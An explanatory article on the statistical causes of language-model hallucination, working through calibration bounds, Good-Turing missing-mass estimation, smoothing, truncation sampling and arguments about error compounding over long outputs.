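# Hallucination as a statistical consequence of predicting text, and whether such errors are unavoidable

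## What does it mean for a language model to predict text, and what counts as a hallucination?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and common chat assistants are language models that have had further training. These systems sometimes produce what researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives the usual short definition: "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

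In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

False training text explains some of these errors, and out-of-date text explains others. Several theorists have argued that a model fitted to text must make some errors of this kind even if every sentence in its training data is true. They do not all mean the same thing by "hallucination" or "must", and this alone explains some of the disagreement about their results.

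### Whole strings and next words

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings, which are finite sequences of words or characters. The definition requires only that each string have a probability between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities add up to 1, regardless of which strings are true.

Nobody could store such a list, because there are far too many strings. The chain rule of probability breaks each number into manageable factors, one per word. For a three-word sentence:

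P(Ana ate soup) = P(Ana) × P(ate | Ana) × P(soup | Ana ate)

The upright bar means "given that the text so far is". Suppose a text starts with "Ana" with probability 0.01, "ate" follows "Ana" with probability 0.2, and "soup" follows "Ana ate" with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.001. (Strictly, the product should also include the probability that the text stops there.) Real models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

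To generate text, the program uses the factors in order. It draws a first word at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, draws the next word given the first, and continues until it draws a stop. This is called sampling. Over many runs, "Ana ate soup" comes out about once in a thousand runs, matching its probability in the whole-string distribution. The program can therefore use the same probabilities to predict the next word of existing text and to write new text.

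Kalai and Vempala use that equivalence to argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, generating text one word at a time cannot be the cause of hallucination. Any distribution over documents can be rewritten as a next-word distribution, and the training objective is identical either way. This counters a popular explanation, in which the model writes "Adam Kalai was born on", has no good way to finish, and makes up a date. But they set computation aside, and a real network with limited computation per word may well get stuck in this way.

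### What the training loss rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to make real text as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

L(p̂) = average, over texts x drawn from p, of −log p̂(x)

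where p is the distribution that real text comes from and p̂ is the model. A text to which the model gives a high probability adds little to the loss; a text to which it gives a tiny probability adds a lot.

Suppose that in the source, the word after "Ana ate" is "soup" half the time, "rice" 30% of the time and "fish" 20%. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 1.03 (in natural logarithms). A model that puts 0.9 on "soup" and 0.05 on each of the others has a higher average loss, about 1.55, because its loss is large whenever the next word is "rice" or "fish". In general, the average loss is lowest when p̂ equals p.

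Those source sentences may all be true, each reporting a different lunch. When someone samples from the model that best predicts them, it will still produce "Ana ate soup" half the time, but the sampled sentence won't report any particular lunch.

Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a longer sentence, which begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" and gives the reviews as the reason. A phone keyboard should suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". Both are good guesses at what a person will type next, and that person knows what happened at lunch. A program that composes such sentences from scratch has no information about the lunch, so most of what it writes will be false. Pretraining optimises a model's probabilities for predicting text, and probabilities that do this well can still produce false statements when used to make assertions.

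Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which answers questions and can decline to answer. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that score well under some reward. A chat model still defines a distribution over strings, but its developers have deliberately moved that distribution away from the frequencies of ordinary text. A theorem that assumes a model fits those frequencies well therefore applies primarily to base models.

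### Valid strings and errors

To prove anything about false output, one has to say which outputs are false. Kalai and colleagues do it by decree. They take a finite set of plausible strings, called X, and divide it into valid strings V and errors E, with no overlap and nothing left over. Among their examples of valid strings are "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday". The errors include a misspelled greeting, a wrong letter count and a wrong birthday. The error rate is the total probability that the model gives to the set E:

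err = p̂(E)

If a model assigns three error strings probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.9 over valid strings, its error rate is 0.1, so in the long run one output in ten is an error. The hallucination rate is the error rate when the set of errors, E, consists of plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood. This definition is crude, as the paper concedes, because it counts a biography with forty correct dates and one wrong one as an error just as much as a biography with no correct dates.

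X excludes gibberish because a hallucination has to be plausible. But Kalai and colleagues note that their main theorem still holds if nonsense strings are added to X and counted as errors too.

### Three meanings of hallucination

The newest common meaning of "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. In this older sense, a hallucination is a statement that its source does not support, whether that source is the prompt, a retrieved document or the training data.

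An answer can be a hallucination in one of these two senses but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine telling a model in its prompt that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, but someone testing general knowledge would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify its reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that nobody can check count as unknown.

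Some theorems use a third definition of hallucination, which doesn't depend on truth or evidence. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, assume an unknown target language K, which is an infinite set of strings, and training examples drawn from a distribution whose support (the set of strings with probability above zero) is exactly K. Any string outside K is a hallucination. They informally interpret K as the facts of the world, but formally it is only a set of strings. In a footnote, they say that mistakes copied from the data ("The Earth is flat") and miscalculations ("1+1 = 3") are not hallucinations. The formal definition does not fully match this, because if the only sums in K are true ones, "1+1 = 3" is outside K and counts as a hallucination, just as an invented birthday does.

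A few cases show how far the meanings diverge.

| Output | Plausible falsehood? | Ungrounded in the training data? | Outside the source's support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday that no text in the source gives | yes | yes | yes |
| A right birthday, hit by luck, that the source can produce but the training sample lacks | no | yes | no |
| "The Earth is flat", copied from a training text | yes | no | no |
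| A right birthday, hit by luck, that no text in the source records | no | yes | yes |

Proofs usually settle by assumption how false statements relate to ungrounded ones. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, that is, p(E) = 0. Every plausible falsehood is then also ungrounded, so a lower bound on the rate of plausible falsehoods is also a lower bound on the rate of ungrounded statements. A proof that a model makes many ungrounded statements, however, would not show how many of them are false, because some happen to be true. Real training text contains errors, so a model can repeat a myth that is false but grounded in its data, and a lower bound on falsehoods is then no longer automatically a lower bound on ungrounded statements.

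The choice of definition also affects which trivial models count as failures. A model that only repeats sentences from an error-free training set never hallucinates in any of the three senses. Kalavasis and colleagues still count it as a failure, because their measure of generation error includes repeats of the training data as well as strings outside K. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors if that reply belongs to V, as it does for Kalai and colleagues. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) instead posits a ground-truth function f with a single correct output f(s) for each input s. Any other output is a hallucination, so this model hallucinates whenever f(s) is not "I don't know".

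When the output is supposed to be grounded in a document in the prompt, a checker can compare the two and discard whatever does not match. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such mismatches must occur. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from any rule, when the training data contains no evidence of them.

### Calibration

The statistical arguments also depend on the idea of calibration, which the statistician A. P. Dawid explained in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if her probabilities match how often it rains. It should rain on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and her 10% and 80% forecasts should match in the same way.

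A forecaster can be calibrated and still know very little, because calibration only rules out misstated confidence. One who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use. One who always knows whether it will rain tomorrow, and so says 0% or 100%, is also calibrated.

A language model's calibration is measured against text, as a weather forecaster's is measured against the weather. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, for each probability z, the pieces of information it generates with probability about z also appear, on average, in a share z of natural text. They measure calibration on information rather than wording because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration on individual words has little to do with facts. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Trigram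 models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish.

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the birthday of a person who never appears in its training data. With nothing to favor one date over another, it should give each a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years. That is a sound forecast, but sampling from it produces a specific date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

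Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If a base model gave some group of strings too much probability overall, scaling the group down would lower the cross-entropy, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 (2023) on a multiple-choice test, which show that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The test covers only choices among the letters A to D, and calibration over freely written facts is much harder to measure.

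### Three claims about unavoidable error

"Hallucination is unavoidable" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in strength.

The weakest claim is that some error has positive probability. This holds for any model that gives every string a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala mention it only in passing, because the probability might be so small that nobody ever sees the error. The measure in Kalavasis and colleagues also belongs in this category, because it depends only on whether a trained generator can output any string outside K. A string outside K with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one that comes up every day.

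A rate claim says that errors make up at least a certain share of outputs. This is the kind of claim that matters in practice, and it needs more premises, above all a distribution over outputs and, if there are prompts, over prompts. Kalai and Vempala prove a rate claim for calibrated models, with a bound that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. They caution that this does not prove hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can lower the rate by giving up some calibration. Researchers have also studied rates in generation in the limit, a more abstract setting in which a learner sees true examples one after another and must produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the learner a certain rate of error and shows that, for every rate, some family of languages can be generated at that rate but not at any lower one.

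The remaining claim is that errors occur on some inputs. Xu and colleagues define a model as hallucinating if, however many examples it has trained on, there is at least one input on which it disagrees with f. They prove that for any computable model there is a computable f that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. Such a model can still be wrong very rarely in use. For example, if the possible prompts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and prompt n arrives with probability 1/2ⁿ, a model that is wrong on every prompt from the 41st onwards fails about once in a trillion prompts.

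*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a formal version of this observation. In a setting compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even though infinitely many inputs still cause it. The paper attributes frequent errors to the data or the algorithm, and notes that the acceptable probability depends on what the system is for.

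## Does giving every string some probability make errors unavoidable?

Before neural networks, most language models were n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. To estimate how likely "soup" is after "Ana ate", the program calculates what fraction of the occurrences of "Ana ate" in the training text are followed by "soup". A continuation that never occurs gets a probability of zero. If it appears in new text, the whole text also gets a probability of zero, because the chain rule multiplies the probabilities of all its words. The cross-entropy is then infinite.

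*The Zero Frequency Problem* (Witten and Bell, 1989) studies this difficulty in text compression. A compressor gives each word a code of about −log₂ P bits, where P is the word's predicted probability, so likely words get short codes. A word with probability zero has no code. The teaching page *The Zero-Frequency Problem in Text Compression* demonstrates this with a short Python program that crashes on such a word. Witten and Bell point out that a compressor almost always has to reserve a little of its code space for the unexpected.

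### Smoothing

Methods that move some probability to unseen events go by the name of smoothing. The simplest, add-one smoothing, adds one to every count:

P(w) = (count(w) + 1) / (N + V)

Here N is the number of symbols seen so far and V is the number of different symbols that could occur. Suppose an alphabet has four letters and a program has seen ten letters of text: five A's, three B's, two C's and no D. Add-one smoothing gives A a probability of 6/14, B 4/14, C 3/14 and D 1/14. D is now possible, and part of its probability comes from A, which drops from 5/10 to 6/14.

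Add-one smoothing distorts probabilities much more with a real vocabulary. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, objects that most word pairs never occur, so the method takes too much probability from the pairs that do. If "San" occurs 100 times, always before "Francisco", and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, smoothing lowers the probability of "Francisco" after "San" from 100% to 101/10,100, or 1%. Other methods take less probability from observed pairs. Some add a fraction instead of one, some fall back on shorter contexts, and the Good-Turing estimate sets the total probability of unseen events from the number of events seen exactly once.

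Smoothing helps a model score text but can make the text it generates incoherent. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) sampled from a 5-gram model with and without uniform smoothing. The unsmoothed model wrote locally coherent text about a quadcopter's sensors. The smoothed model began a sentence about a metabolic disorder, then produced a string of unrelated words. Once it drew a word that had never followed the preceding words in the training text, its last few words formed a sequence it had no counts for, so it could only choose the next word uniformly at random.

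### Full support in neural models

Neural language models do not store counts, but they also give every token some probability. For each token v in its vocabulary, the network computes a score s(v), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v | text so far) = exp(s(v)) / (sum of exp(s(w)) over all tokens w)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. A string's probability is a product of finitely many such factors and is therefore positive too, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, remark. Statisticians say that such a model has full support. (On a real computer, a low enough score can round to a probability of zero.)

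The pretraining loss also discourages probabilities near zero, for the same reason that n-gram models need smoothing. Developers often train on each text only once, so every training step brings new text. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model therefore has to keep some probability on words it has no evidence for.

The simplest argument that errors are unavoidable is that every finite string has positive probability and at least one is a plausible falsehood, so the hallucination rate is above zero. This argument is valid and requires no assumption about calibration or the quality of the training data, but it doesn't establish how far above zero the rate is. If one continuation's score is 20 below the best one's, its probability is exp(−20) times the best one's, or about two billionths of it, and someone who sampled the next word once a second would wait about fifteen years to see it.

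A large vocabulary can make the tail matter more than this suggests. If 50,000 tokens all score 20 below the best one, together they get about one ten-thousandth of the probability, and roughly one in ten texts of 1,000 tokens will contain at least one of them. With a gap of 30, the figure falls to about one text in 200,000, though every string has some probability in both cases.

Errors from the far tail also don't look much like hallucinations. They tend to be out-of-place words, like those in the smoothed 5-gram sample, whereas a hallucination is plausible. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama produced other titles in the same style. All three titles were wrong, and so were the years given with them. Nothing suggests that the models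 had drawn unlikely words.

### Cutting off the tail

Developers can remove full support when they generate text. The model's probabilities don't change, but the decoding algorithm, which picks the next token, ignores most of them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds p.

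After "Ana ate", a model might give "soup" a probability of 0.5, "rice" 0.3, "fish" 0.15 and thousands of other words a combined 0.05. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps "soup" and "rice" and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 also keeps "fish". Both methods give the words they drop a probability of exactly zero, so the one-line argument no longer applies to the program's output.

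Truncation does little to prevent errors about the missing birthday, though, because it keeps the most probable strings, and false dates are among them. Of the 365 equally likely dates, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps 329 and greedy decoding keeps one, but either way the date produced has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Hewitt and colleagues describe conditions under which truncation removes every bad continuation. They treat the model as a mixture of the true next-word distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, with most of the weight, for example at least 0.8, on the true one. A word that could never come next then has a very small probability, about 0.000004 at most for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so a suitable threshold removes all such words. This is a reasonable description of tail noise, but its assumptions exclude the birthday case, because a model that spreads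 its probability over 365 dates when only one is true has far less than 80% of its weight on the truth.

Cutting the tail also removes good continuations. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation. The token that ends a text can be cut in the same way. Welleck and colleagues construct a model that always ranks this token last. Ordinary sampling from the model eventually stops with probability 1, but greedy, top-k and top-p decoding never stop. They fix top-k and top-p sampling by always keeping the end token available.

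### The compounding argument

Even a tiny chance of error per token might matter if it accumulates over a long text. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known proponent of this argument. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, draws a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. He writes e for the probability that any token takes the text out of the smaller tree, and concludes that for an answer of n tokens

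P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.37, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The 2024 slide does not mention independence, but in an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" before drawing the exponential conclusion from it. By September 2025 his slides included the condition, according to a trade-press report, PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. He still regards large language models as essentially a dead end, Brown University (2026) reported after a lecture there.

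Independence is in fact less important than its critics and LeCun himself suggest. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves the tree of correct answers, e₂ the probability that the second does so given that the first did not, and so on. By the chain rule, the probability of still being in the tree after n tokens is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

The chance that a text contains no errors is the product of (1 − e) over its tokens, where e is the risk of an error at each token given that there have been none so far. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The product falls exponentially with length if every e stays above some fixed positive number, but it does not fall to zero if the risks shrink fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never drops below one half, however long the text. The argument that long texts must go wrong therefore depends on how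 the risk changes along a text and on whether a text can recover from an error.

### How the risk changes along a text

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. They separate "key" tokens, such as names, facts and logical connectives, from tokens that grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, their formula is

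P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate on ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context.

Concentrating errors in a few tokens does not by itself make an error-free text more likely. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has ten token errors on average. If every token has a 1% risk of error, the text is error-free with probability 0.00004. If the risk falls only on 90 key tokens, at about 11% each, that probability is 0.00002. It declines more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. If key tokens were always 9% of the text, k would grow in proportion to n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than that, because even a book involves a limited number of critical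 decisions. If k stopped at 90 with a 1% risk each, a text of any length would be correct with probability 0.40. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also cite majority voting, in which a program samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. This is weaker evidence against LeCun's formula than they take it to be, because independent errors would produce the same gain. Attempts that go wrong in different ways give scattered answers, so the correct answer wins the vote. Voting also doesn't help with Kalai's birthday, where three attempts gave three different wrong dates.

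Other evidence suggests that the risk can rise after a mistake. During pretraining a model predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the extra errors that build up from it and found that perplexity, the usual measure of average loss per word, mostly doesn't reflect them. The paper suggests that this buildup is one cause of the repetitive, incoherent text that GPT-2 produces under greedy decoding.

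Arithmetic can be used to test whether a model's errors are independent of each other. The last digit of 37 × 48 depends only on 7 × 8, so errors in the earlier digits of the answer should not affect it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that language models predict the last digit more accurately, and with more confidence, when the digits before it are correct. The errors are therefore not independent, and an early error makes later ones more likely, which makes long wrong answers worse. But the paper also takes this as a sign that a model's internal state differs between correct and incorrect beginnings, and that difference might help detect errors.

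*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for rising risk. If each step has a baseline failure probability q and earlier failures add to it in proportion to a number c, the failure probability at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, it rises from 1% at the first step to 7% at the forty-first. These values are illustrative, since the paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit q or c to any model.

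### Recovering from an error

In the LessWrong forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a commenter objects that a model can write a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error then rises and falls within one text. Reasoning models can do this in the long working they write before answering. Arbuzov and colleagues call such corrections routine, but they cite the forum discussion as their source and do not measure how often a correction succeeds.

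Even a modest rate of recovery from errors would make long reasoning much more likely to end up on a correct line. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, and one that has gone wrong returns to a correct line with probability 0.01 at each token. After 1,000 tokens, the reasoning is on a correct line about 91% of the time, compared with 37% if errors are permanent, and the 91% does not fall further as the reasoning gets longer.

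Formal versions of the compounding argument tend to assume that a model cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares the output with a reference text and assumes that adding tokens to both never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise holds that the model itself cannot roll back an early local error, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning with erasure. Ordinary decoding cannot delete a token, but the model can still write "that is wrong" after it. Whether this repairs the error depends on what people are grading. An earlier error does no harm if only the final answer counts, but if every date in a biography counts, a wrong date that the model never retracts leaves the biography wrong.

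In LeCun's own picture, recovery is impossible by definition, because a text leaves the tree of correct answers only when no continuation could make it correct. On this reading, e includes only the errors that later text cannot correct, and there may be very few of these when only the final answer is graded.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that work with a verifier, a program that checks the output. There is good reason to doubt this, because a verifier can let the model correct its errors. If each step of a 100-step proof fails 10% of the time, a single pass succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If a proof checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, the proof takes about 111 attempts at individual steps on average. This works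 because the checker can identify bad steps. A checker would need a record of a stranger's birthday to identify a wrong date in the same way.

### Writing one word at a time

Kalai and colleagues argue, under the heading "Not merely autocomplete", that word-by-word output is statistically no more significant in a language model than in a human speaker, who also produces one word at a time. They reject blaming errors on token-by-token generation, an easy conclusion to draw from LeCun's formula because it counts tokens.

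Their reason is that predicting whole texts is equivalent to predicting next words. The losses on the three words of "Ana ate soup" (4.61, 1.61 and 0.69) add up to 6.91, the loss on the whole sentence, so both kinds of prediction give the same training objective.

The probability of each next word also depends on what can follow it. Suppose the source contains "Adam Kalai was born in autumn" but no text that gives his date of birth. A model that matched the source exactly would give "on" a probability of zero after "Adam Kalai was born", so it would never start a phrase that required a date. If all the source texts are true, sampling from such a model word by word produces only true texts.

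Computing those probabilities may be much harder than defining them. To find the right probability for "on", a network has to account for every way the text could continue, using a fixed number of layers. Kalai and Vempala compare the statistical equivalence to saying that a program can output a book in one pass, word by word, even though writing a book usually takes many drafts. LeCun complains in the podcast that the model spends the same computation on each token whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. By his account, total computation grows with the number of tokens, so writing out longer working gives a reasoning model more computation but also more chances to make a mistake.

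Prompts also make errors harder to avoid, because a user can supply an opening that the model would never have produced. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no factual list of names can follow. A truthful continuation is still possible, such as "actually never mind, I have no idea", but a base model assigns it little probability because its training data contain few such retractions.

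## How often must a well-calibrated model state false facts?

Full support guarantees only that errors have nonzero probability, which may be negligible. Kalai and Vempala derive an error rate from the share of facts missing from the training data. Suppose a fifth of the true statements in new text are missing from that data. A calibrated model must then give about a fifth of its probability to statements missing from that data. If nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false, and vastly more of them are false, nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

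### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything that a sample has missed. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The problem is difficult because unobserved facts all have an observed frequency of zero, so adding up their frequencies gives an estimate of zero however small the sample is.

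The Good-Turing estimate instead uses the singleton rate, which is the share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once in the sample. If we remove one example from a sample of n, its fact is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when it was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of examples whose fact would be new to someone who had seen all the others.

The algebra is short. Suppose the source produces a certain fact with probability p each time, independently. The fact is absent from all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and when it is absent it adds p to the missing mass. Adding up over all facts gives

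expected missing mass = sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ

The same fact occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n examples could be the one that contains it. Each singleton adds 1/n to the singleton rate, so the n cancels:

expected singleton rate = sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves

gap = sum of p × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Since np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is a probability, it is at most 1, and so p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1/n. The gap is an average of these terms, weighted by the probabilities p, which add up to 1, so it lies between 0 and 1/n for every possible source. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) explains that this bias equals the singletons' expected total probability divided by n.

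Suppose half of all reports in a source are about Ana's soup, and ten other lunches account for 5% each. Someone collects ten reports and finds Ana's soup five times, Ben's rice twice, and three other lunches once each. The singleton rate is 3/10. Six of the ten rarer lunches don't appear in the sample, so the true missing mass is 6 × 0.05, or 0.30, the same as the singleton rate.

That agreement is partly luck. If five of the ten reports had been about Ana's soup and the other five had each been about a different lunch, the singleton rate would have been 0.50 and the missing mass 0.25. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the singleton rate is 0.316 and the missing mass is 0.300, a gap of 0.016, which is well under 1/10.

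In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire derived a range that contains the actual missing mass with high probability, which an average alone doesn't provide. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the Good-Turing estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.61/n for n examples. The typical error is then at most about 0.78/√n, which is 0.25 for ten examples and less than 0.001 for a million.

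These guarantees apply to the estimate's absolute error, and its relative error can be much worse. If a source repeats one common fact and mentions another once in a million documents, a sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain no singletons. The estimate is then zero, so its absolute error is only a millionth but its relative error is 100%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms for every source. A bound on hallucination based on the singleton rate can therefore be informative only when that rate is well above the sampling error.

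### The setting of the theorem

Kalai and Vempala call an arbitrary, plausible piece of information a factoid. A factoid may be true or false, but it can't be something that follows from a rule, such as 17 < 252395. In their setup, chance determines which factoids are true and how often the source of the training data mentions each one. The training data are n documents drawn independently from that source.

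Several of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Each document contains at most one factoid, the training data contain no false ones, and the world never changes. The model writes without a prompt, or always with the same one, such as "Document:". They chose this ideal setting so that nobody could blame the resulting errors on bad data or misleading questions. They concede that real text might lower the minimum rate in some respects, for example because documents contain several facts.

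Two further assumptions make the task harder. The first, sparsity, is that falsehoods far outnumber facts. For any real reference to a paper, one can make up a vast number of plausible references to papers that don't exist. The second, regularity, is that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and are expected to appear equally often in the source.

In this framework, a fact is something the source can produce, and a hallucination is any factoid it cannot, as Das and Srivastava (2026) emphasise in *Innovation*. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala adopt this definition to simplify the notation and say that the results hold without it, provided the world also determines separately which factoids are true.

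Exact regularity is a strong requirement that even simple examples violate. Suppose each person eats one lunch a day, chosen at random from 100 foods and 100 places. Of the 10,000 possible reports about Ana's lunch on Tuesday, one is true. If the training data include that report, the other 9,999 are certainly false, while each possible report about a lunch missing from the data still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true.

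Kalai and Vempala account for this with r, the ratio of the chance that the likeliest unseen factoid is true to the average chance. If the training data cover half of all lunches, r is about 2. If the data cover all lunches but one, r is about equal to the number of lunches, which is the limit Kalai and Vempala state for this example. r is far larger when people are predictable. If Ana has soup at the same café every day, next Tuesday's soup is much more likely than any other unseen lunch. A learning algorithm can pick up that pattern, and the model may then hallucinate less.

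### Calibration over facts

Kalai and Vempala define calibration by grouping all factoids that the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability of the group's members in the source.

Suppose the source reports soup with probability 0.5, rice with 0.3 and fish with 0.2, and never reports pizza because nobody ate any. A model gives soup and rice 0.4 each, and fish and pizza 0.1 each. The model is perfectly calibrated, because the source's probabilities average 0.4 for soup and rice and 0.1 for fish and pizza, but it falsely reports pizza one time in ten.

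Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each factoid and the average source probability in that factoid's group. A second model gives soup and rice 0.45 each, and fish and pizza 0.05 each. Each probability differs from its group's average by 0.05, so the miscalibration is 0.1. This model gives the common lunches too much probability, but it reports pizza only half as often as the calibrated model.

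A real model would give nearly every factoid a slightly different probability. Nearly every group would then have one member, and calibration would require the model to match the source almost exactly. Kalai and Vempala therefore pool factoids with similar probabilities into a chosen number of bins, each with about the same share of the model's output. Their theorem holds for any number of bins.

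The theorem measures calibration over groups of factoids rather than tokens, so it doesn't require a trigram model to hallucinate. A trigram model produces gibberish that contains no factoids, which makes it badly miscalibrated by this measure, however well it matches the source's word frequencies. Kalai and Vempala think this explains why modern models hallucinate more than trigram models did. Calibration over factoids is hard to measure because it requires adding up a model's probability over every wording of a fact, so they suggest testing the theory on artificial data in which each fact has a standard form.

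### The bound

For exactly regular facts, the theorem gives the following inequality, which holds for any learning algorithm with probability at least 99% over the choice of world and training data:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

The constants depend on the required confidence. If δ is the probability that the inequality fails, the full version, Corollary 1 in the paper, is

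hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − (3/δ) × (facts / falsehoods) − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

With δ = 0.01, the factor 3/δ is 300 and the square-root term is about 6.2/√n, which Kalai and Vempala round up to 7/√n. The text of the preprint instead gives 6/√n and a constant of 60. In the conference version, Kalai and Vempala corrected the 6 but left the 60. The formula gives both numbers, after rounding, when δ = 0.05, so they may be left over from a draft that used 95% confidence.

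Suppose the training data consist of a million documents, and 200,000 of them contain a fact that no other document mentions. The singleton rate is 0.20. Let the miscalibration be 0.02, and let there be one fact for every million falsehoods. The bound is

0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1727

At least 17% of the model's output is then false. No better architecture or learning algorithm can lower this minimum while the miscalibration stays at 0.02.

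With less favorable numbers, the inequality gives no useful bound. For 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, and for one fact per thousand falsehoods, the third term is 0.3. Either term alone exceeds the singleton rate in the example.

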